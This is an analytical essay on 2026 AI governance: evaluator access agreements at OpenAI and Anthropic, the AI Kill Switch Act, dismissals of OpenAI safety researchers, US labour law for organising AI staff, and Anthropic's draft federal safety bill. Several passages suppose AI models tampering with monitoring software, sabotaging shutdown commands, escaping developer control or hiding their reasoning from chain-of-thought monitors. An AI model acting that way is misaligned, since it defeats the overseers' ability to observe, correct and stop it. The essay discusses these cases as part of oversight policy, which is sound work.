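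OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes in detail.

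| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company laptops and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and records |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Free with approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with others who approach it |
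| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can request narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Suppose an engineer notices a model tampering with the software that monitors it and wants to tell the evaluators. At Anthropic, she could speak to METR as she would to a colleague, and METR could publish its assessment. At OpenAI, unless she were on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company early in the conversation. Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

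Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the attack until the company dismissed him, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

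OpenAI has so far kept only part of Altman's promise. It gives evaluators valuable access to unreleased models and training records, but they need permission to talk to most colleagues, so they do not have the access an employee has. Anthropic has come much closer to providing that. Mowshowitz still argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving evaluators everything they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

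The evaluators may be able to enforce particular terms of their agreements, but nobody can compel either company to renew the agreements. Apollo's four months of work will end in spring 2027 unless OpenAI extends it.

### A president who refused to slow down

Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay appeared, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In China, the Global Times newspaper attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

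The employees wanted only the means to slow down, so Trump had not, strictly speaking, refused their request. The same month, when he hosted Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. The agreement is the closest development since July to the international effort the employees had in mind, but a hotline does not help either government verify that the other has slowed a training run. Amodei praised the White House for the agreement in November, in connection with the third step of his own plan.

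On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Among other measures, the companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, but companies that had not volunteered for this kind of outside scrutiny are now expected to accept it. They include xAI, few of whose staff signed the July letter.

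The accord may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised, because the company can choose to be judged by the easier of the two commitments. "Auditors or evaluators" is a lower standard than employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord's terms, but points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

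### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, the only binding measure in the table, did not result from the letter. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Several AI safety groups supported the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

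The bill would require developers to keep the ability to restrict, slow or shut down their systems. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to train and earn at least $500 million a year. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, such as a system that sabotages a shutdown command, or unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had complied.

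Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not profitably ignore the law for long. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the larger fine for a while than to switch off its main product.

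Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could act quickly enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might do only what the law required instead of competing to be safer. His first objection is convincing for a fast cyberattack, but less so for a model that misbehaves for weeks. The second is weaker, because such competition did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

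The bill may not cover that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Legislators would have to extend the bill to internal systems to cover such attacks, which would also bring it closer to covering the automated research that worried the employees.

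Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it does not, he can try again in the next House, where Democrats will have a majority and he will be their fourth-ranking leader.

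## Resigning or organising at the American labs

Six weeks after the July letter, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Within a month OpenAI had dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, and a new group was helping employees of AI companies to organise. Staff who shared Coxon's fears had to decide whether they could do more by leaving or by staying and acting together.

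### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff soften this for the press. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his complaint that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

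Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrongdoing. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He was therefore not a whistleblower under the laws described earlier, which protect reports of violations or specific dangers. He was describing what insiders believe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, soon called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he added that current models pose no such threat.

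Coxon had little to gain financially, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for the product. He left Anthropic after four months, and its stock begins to vest after six. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, presumably shares from his time at OpenAI.

He wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He did not say who should impose the ban or what the penalty for breaking it should be.

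Colleagues reacted immediately. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to The Irish Times. The newspaper interviewed a dozen employees of several AI companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging executives to pause development. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to slow down. Fortune (2026) notes that earlier resignations of this kind had mostly been aimed at OpenAI, which made a departure from the company with the strongest reputation for caution more significant. Later in September, David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, also resigned. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that he wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

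Coxon's influence on executives is harder to measure. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation. Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, and at 3,800 words it may already have been in preparation. Coxon probably affected its timing more than its content. Representative Ro Khanna responded to the outcry by calling for an AI regulatory agency, which Congress has not created.

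### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, cites the case as a reason to organise. It claims that OpenAI accused the three of leaking and that the accusations "now seem to be false". The evidence is not strong enough to support that conclusion, although OpenAI has done little to support its accusations.

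The dispute began with a technical question about keeping AI models' reasoning readable. Current models reason in a written scratchpad, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of bad intentions. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential 2025 paper on why developers should preserve it. By August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI were proposing that companies agree not to build designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni shared a version of the proposal without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

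On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". The company then investigated the leak. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff suspected Greenblatt of being the source, asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set their messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

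The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* lists. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access, and that she opened the email by mistake and reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told reporters that the company had no problem with the access itself.

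In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' public letter and says its decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company has not said publicly what the breach was, so outsiders cannot check the charge. It may have legal reasons for not saying, and it may have had good grounds for the dismissals. It has not been proven that OpenAI dismissed the three for their advocacy.

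In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as promised, keep its models monitorable, let safety staff talk openly with outside experts, and set written rules for how employees may work with outside groups. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, but that it would have said so in any case. Korbak reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns.

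California's SB 53 might help the three if they sued, because they worked on safety and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. A court would still have to decide whether he had reported a specific and substantial danger or had only taken a side in a debate about research policy.

### Whether to leave

In the post *Against SURA*, Alexander criticised the idea that employees who fear AI should quit. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, safety-minded companies and countries should stop even if others keep racing, and safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role and however responsible their company.

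Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. He thinks that without one, humanity's chances depend on how many people inside the leading companies take the danger seriously, so a campaign that persuades those people to leave makes that outcome more dangerous. Mowshowitz accepts that the need to prepare for a world without a pause is Alexander's strongest point. But he disputes that resignations do much harm in that world, and believes that people who quit while raising the alarm clearly help. He also rejects the argument that someone else would do the work anyway.

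Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a global pause, and that humanity's chance of survival is 95 per cent with a pause and 75 per cent without one. If a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause by two percentage points, the overall chance of survival rises by 0.4 points. Losing careful staff would cancel that gain if it cut the chance of survival without a pause by about half a point. For someone who puts the chance of survival without a pause at 20 per cent, the same resignations add 1.5 points, and it would take a cut of nearly two points to cancel the gain. Pessimists about technical safety therefore have more reason to favour quitting, even if they agree with optimists about the effects of resignations.

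Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent, and thinks a very good effort without a global pause would succeed at least nine times in ten. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Others object on principle to working at the labs. Holly Elmore, who heads the campaign group PauseAI US, says nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira records her calling one recruit a sellout.

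For everyone else, whether to resign depends largely on the job. Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable when Coxon left, while OpenAI lost people who were trying to keep its models under observation when it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. A rule that all four should leave does not account for this difference. An employee can also threaten to resign many times but can resign only once. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies give way partly because they fear their staff will decide they are the villains. He would like more staff to object loudly from inside, and sometimes to quit and speak out.

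### The case for organising

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is for employees who stay at their companies. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, and asked those staying to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". It began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Alexander writes that the coalition already supports interested employees and is looking at other ways to organise. Neither he nor The Irish Times names its founders or gives a membership figure, so it is unclear how many people it could call on in a dispute.

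Alexander argues that organising could work because frontier researchers are scarce. He thinks a dozen of the best could make their company listen by threatening to walk out, whatever the law said. They would not need to win an election or even call themselves a union. He suggests they could demand that the company set a deadline for admitting independent evaluators, or provide figures on how it divides its computing power.

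Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to document one retreat by a senior executive, which is some evidence that informal pressure works. But researchers differ in how much leverage they have, and those who make models more capable are the scarcest and best paid. OpenAI dismissed three respected safety researchers at once and accepted the bad publicity, which suggests that safety staff cannot assume the company will want to keep them and would need colleagues from the core research teams to join them.

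### One demand under American labour law

Suppose a group of researchers at OpenAI tells its managers not to train a model design that is harder to monitor. Alexander's example is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning could be hidden. How far the law would protect the researchers depends on what they do next.

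The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, meaning action by two or more workers over their working conditions, with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. Two researchers who object together over a model's transparency are clearly acting in concert. It is less clear that they are acting for their "mutual aid or protection" as employees, which the Act also requires, because transparency is a feature of the product.

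Employees could strengthen their case by tying the design to their own jobs. They might argue that managers will hold them responsible for supervising a system they cannot read, or that the design will speed up the automation of their work. Alexander relies on the second argument. He concedes that a disaster for everybody would probably not count as a workplace issue merely because it would also kill the staff.

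Going public would add a risk of dismissal. In *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians for disloyalty because they had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. Researchers who tell the press that a model is dangerous should therefore explain how the complaint relates to their working conditions, and even then they could not disclose trade secrets freely.

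The penalties are modest too. If OpenAI dismissed the group illegally, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, could order the company to reinstate them with back pay, but could not fine it. The back pay would be reduced by whatever they had earned elsewhere, so a researcher whom a competitor hired within a week might be owed almost nothing.

#### Who counts as an employee

The Act does not protect supervisors, a category that includes anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. A research lead who decides which colleague runs which experiment may well be a supervisor, in which case OpenAI could lawfully dismiss her for joining the group. Directing AI agents would not make a researcher a supervisor, because the agents are not employees.

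The courts also deny labour-law protection to managers who make company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court held that professors who effectively decided what the university taught, and to whom, were managers. Most researchers do not have such power. But if OpenAI granted researchers a council with a real vote on which designs to train, the council's members might lose their protection. The people whose departure would hurt a company most are often senior, so the exclusions leave some of them unprotected.

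#### What a company must discuss

An employer has to bargain with a union only if the union has majority support, shown through an election or other recognised means. Even then, the law distinguishes mandatory subjects, such as pay, hours and working conditions, from permissive ones, which either side may refuse to discuss. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court listed "product type and design" among decisions that affect employment only indirectly, so a demand that a lab not train a particular model design is very likely permissive.

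OpenAI could therefore decline to negotiate about the design, but it would have to bargain over any effects on working conditions, such as extra monitoring duties or job losses. The union could ask for a larger monitoring team, which might make the design more expensive to use. But it could not hold up an agreement on pay until the company gave in on the design, because it is illegal to insist on a permissive subject until talks deadlock. A formal union would in this respect have less freedom than an informal group, and Alexander does not expect AI staff to unionise.

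#### Refusing the work

In Alexander's example, staff jointly refuse to work on the looped transformer. If they continue their other projects and draw their pay, they are holding a partial strike, which the Act generally does not protect, so OpenAI could dismiss them. A full walkout over working conditions is protected, but under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) the company may permanently replace the strikers. Replaced strikers who offer to return without conditions keep a right to their old jobs, or similar ones, when these become vacant. Alexander's description of this as replacing strikers and then firing them is therefore slightly too harsh.

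If the walkout is only about the danger to the public, OpenAI may dismiss everyone who takes part. Alexander accepts this but argues that the company would be reluctant to lose them. That is plausible for forty pretraining researchers in the middle of an important project, but less so for four people on a safety team, who are the most likely to object.

#### Asking a legislature instead

The group could also campaign for a law that required monitorable designs. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), workers at a Texas paper company wanted to distribute a newsletter on their own time. It urged their colleagues to oppose adding an anti-union law to the state constitution and criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court held that the Act protected the workers, because employees may try to improve their position through legislatures as well as through their employer. But it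 warned that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests to qualify.

US labour law might not protect employees who campaign for a bill on making AI models easier to monitor, because the subject may be too remote from their working conditions. Campaigning would be much more likely to be protected if the bill also protected the staff who monitor the models, or required companies to employ enough of them, so researchers have a legal reason to ask for both. The Supreme Court's *Eastex* decision concerned leaflets rather than strikes, and staff who stopped work to influence Congress would have far less protection.

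California's Labor Code also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities or to use the threat of dismissal to make them follow a political line. This protection applies whether or not the cause concerns working conditions. A San Francisco researcher who campaigns for a safety bill in her free time is therefore better protected than one who refuses an assignment. She is also seeking a law, which her employer could not later withdraw.

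### A deal between two groups of staff

Alexander also claims that workers could solve a problem their managers cannot. Suppose Altman says OpenAI must build the looped transformer because Anthropic otherwise will. OpenAI's organisers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they said yes, each company would have the confidence in the other that it needs to hold back in the Stag Hunt described earlier.

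Companies hesitate to make such a deal themselves because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Congress exempted unions in 1914 and strengthened the exemption in 1932, because otherwise any strike for higher pay might count as a conspiracy. The exemption protects workers who pursue their own interests as workers and do not combine with businesses. The Supreme Court has set its limits in three relevant cases.

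| Case | What the union did | Why the exemption did not apply | A comparable deal at AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Allen Bradley v. Local 3* (1945) | Joined New York manufacturers and contractors in shutting outside electrical equipment out of the city | It had combined with businesses to control a market | Executives use their staff's strike threats to arrange a joint slowdown |
| *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) | Allegedly agreed with large coal companies to impose their wage scale on smaller ones | A union may not promise one employer to impose terms on another | OpenAI drops the design in return for its union's promise to extract the same from Anthropic |
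| *Connell v. Plumbers Local 100* (1975) | Picketed a contractor, whose workers it did not represent, until it agreed to use only unionised subcontractors | The deal restrained competition in ways that went beyond wages and working conditions | A union makes a cloud company refuse customers that train the design |

The two staff groups would be safest if they reached their decisions separately, for their own reasons, and made no promises to management. *Pennington* allows a union to seek the same terms from every employer as long as the policy is its own. A direct agreement between the groups is riskier. A court might accept it if it concerned monitoring duties or job losses, but a pact about which products may exist looks like a restraint on the product market, where the exemption is weakest. Quiet encouragement from managers would weaken the exemption further. Alexander admits his example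 may be a borderline case and that a "nod-and-wink deal" between Altman and Amodei would make it harder to defend.

He is less convincing when he predicts that any sanctions would probably be weak and that courts might not rule before AI transforms the world. A company or customer that proves an antitrust injury can claim three times its losses, which could be ruinous if the delayed product was worth billions, so employees who relied on his forecast would be risking their savings.

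Staff groups at different labs can reassure each other with less legal risk if each announces publicly, without consulting the other, what its members will refuse to build. They can also lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that antitrust law does not reach joint efforts to persuade the government, and it confirmed this in *Pennington*. The protection covers companies as well as unions, so OpenAI, Anthropic and the staff of both can jointly ask Congress to ban a design, even if agreeing among themselves to avoid it would be legally risky.

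### Few unions, and perhaps little time

Very few American technology workers have a union. The labour law scholar Kate Andrias reports in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that union membership is 6 per cent in the private sector and 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services. The second figure includes people such as lawyers and accountants, so it is only a rough guide to AI companies. Nearly 70 per cent of Americans approve of unions, so low membership is not a sign of general hostility to them.

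The usual explanation for technology workers' reluctance to organise is cultural. They are well paid, see themselves as professionals on the same side as management, and believe in their company's mission. Andrias thinks belief in the mission can also push people to organise, because those who joined a company to benefit society feel betrayed when it builds something they consider harmful. Coxon's colleagues fit Andrias's description better than the usual one.

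Worsening conditions have also changed minds. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, reports that technology companies had laid off close to 400,000 people since 2025, and that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the use of their computer activity to train AI. A Meta worker in London told her that colleagues had long considered high pay in return for the risk of layoffs a "fair deal", but no longer did. Researchers at frontier developers still have high pay and face far less risk of layoffs for now, so they may be the last to organise for this reason. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, calls for organising that looks beyond labour law and shop-floor issues. Safety campaigners would have to do that anyway, because the law requires employers to discuss little of the safety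 agenda.

Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that if AI researchers succeed in automating their own work, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. Automation is also the safety issue on which American labour law helps them most, since a recognised union can demand bargaining over how automation affects jobs and sometimes over the decision to automate. But a union drive can take many months, and the work may be automated by the time talks begin.

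The decline may not be steady. If AI agents did most of a company's research and fifty people directed them, a strike by those fifty could stop more work than a strike by a thousand does today. Their power would last only until the company could do without them too. They would also choose which research the company pursued, so a court might decide that they were managers, who have no legal right to organise.

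## Employers' lobbying, political money and draft laws

Employees who ask legislators for a safety law compete with their own employers, who have lobbyists, campaign money and lawyers who can draft the bill. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*), but declined to say how widely, according to The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

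The draft would turn several voluntary practices into federal duties. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the largest developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly. Critics focused on how the government could stop a dangerous model, how little the draft required of the evaluators, and its effect on state law.

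### How a stop order would work

The procedure below combines details from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), and Wiblin, the source for the 45-day limit.

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. The Secretary of Commerce personally approves a detailed case against the model. No other federal department or official may suspend it.
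3. Commerce applies to a single court, the US District Court for the District of Columbia.
4. The government must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The government must also explain how and when the harm would happen, and prove that no milder measure would prevent it.
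5. The judge decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and considers the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
6. The order expires after 45 days. To renew it, the government has to prove the whole case again.

Keeping a model out of use for a year would therefore take nine successful applications. A short limit makes sense for an emergency power, since a developer might fix the fault within weeks. But a developer could also wait for the order to lapse, and officials would then have to show again that an unused model was still an imminent danger.

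Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within the next year would be enough, because a judge might not consider it "present or impending", the words the draft uses. The main rival bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the same problem because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk in the same words. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July.

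Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics on 18 October. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, but thought a power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and objects that the comparison counts against the draft, because workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order before the employer has had notice. Anthropic's policy framework had mentioned similar provisional measures in June, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

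Mowshowitz also complains, too strongly, that the attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered anything under the draft's thresholds. Cimino points out that developers would have to report a model that breaks containment and gets into outside systems, and that a court could halt a model's internal use as well as its release. Such an attack would therefore be reportable, but it would probably not justify a stop order unless a judge took it as a sign that something much worse was close.

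Anthropic has reason to fear an administration with wide discretion. The Pentagon had banned its products in February. In June, export controls forced the company to suspend access to two models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, co-author of the whistleblower law study described earlier, thinks that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the shutdown power if they distrusted the president. However, Cimino says the draft would leave export controls in place, so it would not have prevented the June suspension. As a better safeguard, Wiblin proposes letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that an administration that chose to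 ignore a dangerous model could no longer block every case.

### What the states would lose

Congress can override state law either by saying so in a statute or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that courts infer that it meant to. Some federal standards still allow states to set stricter rules. Anthropic's draft would not allow this for public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it would override most of the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still legislate on child safety and whistleblowers, and people could still sue under state common law.

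Another clause concerns the power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whether "by statute, regulation, order, judicial decree, or other action". Hashim reads the clause as taking this power from state legislatures and courts. Wiblin notes that the leaked text never connects it to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep the power. The drafters probably meant to connect the two, since the clause has no other obvious purpose. The clause could soon matter in a lawsuit against OpenAI, in which eight states want a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. If Congress enacted the clause with that connection, OpenAI could argue that no state could obtain such an order on grounds of catastrophic risk.

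In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied against it, which angered White House officials, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium. Duffy (2025), in *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*, describes the next attempt to block state laws, a draft executive order directing the attorney general to challenge them in court. Unions of technology employees were among the hundreds of organisations that wrote to Congress opposing the renewed push.

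Preemption returned in June 2026 in the draft Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for the three-year override of state laws described earlier (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill as written would do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft.

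State laws are the main thing safety advocates can bargain with in Congress. Cimino says that some members are unlikely to vote for an AI bill unless it limits regulation somewhere. Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, argues that advocates gain by waiting because every new state law improves their position in Washington. Mowshowitz also argued for waiting, objecting to offering preemption of state laws to a Congress with weeks left to run when Democrats looked likely to win the House, as they then did.

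### Anthropic's own test

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. The table compares the framework with the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Publish standards, explore licensing, perhaps assign evaluators at random | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | Must register, but need no licence and meet no set standard |
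| New rules | An agency can keep guidance current, with safeguards | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them yearly | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| Stopping a model | Several options, including orders by an agency | Government can halt deployment | Only a judge, on Commerce's application |
| State frontier laws | Override only in return for a rigorous federal law | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, perhaps including the power to halt a model |

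The draft fails the test, as Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, objected within hours of the leak. He added that parts of it were weaker than existing state law. Licensing may be the most serious omission. Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, though the fee could not depend on the result, and Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Only another act of Congress could fix the system, because the Commerce Department could not write standards later and states could not fill the gap.

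Anthropic's draft bill improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Bullock credits it with continuous evaluation and better access to information. Hashim says it has good security rules and some provision for the risks of automated AI research. He also acknowledges that Anthropic has gone further than its competitors, none of which had offered a similar bill.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that the draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to iXBT.com's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ* (2026). The June framework sets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. But it covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion, and few startups pass either mark. If the draft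 keeps these financial conditions, Sacks's objection is weak.

Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc reported, and promised to clarify that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. Wiblin notes that this still would not let a state itself halt a model. In early November, Baker Botts still described the text as an early private draft.

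### What the staff had asked for

About a tenth of Anthropic's employees signed the July letter asking only for the means to pace automated AI development. The draft does not include any. Cimino said that ideas like those in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company had not worked out whether or how to put them into law, and that it would look at policies for adjusting the industry's speed "in the coming months".

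The draft comes close to the letter on one point. Companies do automated research internally, often with unreleased models, so a court order against internal use could apply to the activity that worried the signatories. Cimino says Anthropic made this adjustment because of the summer's incidents. But a court could use the power only against an imminent catastrophe, whereas the signatories wanted a way to buy time before one was imminent.

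Some Anthropic employees have backed much stronger laws. Jan Leike, for example, had supported SB 1047, which put the burden on companies to take care, whereas Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government to prove danger. Wiblin complained that the company's private lobbying had made it very hard for insiders to object, and urged employees to speak up once the text was public. It is unclear how many people at Anthropic had seen the draft before Politico saw it.

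### OpenAI's national rules and an industry standards body

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026 and called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. The blueprint included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a condition for selling to the government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), these central requirements depend on evaluation methods and metrics that do not exist yet. A company therefore risks little by endorsing the requirements now, and how strict they become will depend on who writes the tests.

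On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who in July had proposed an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of its funding, because it would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

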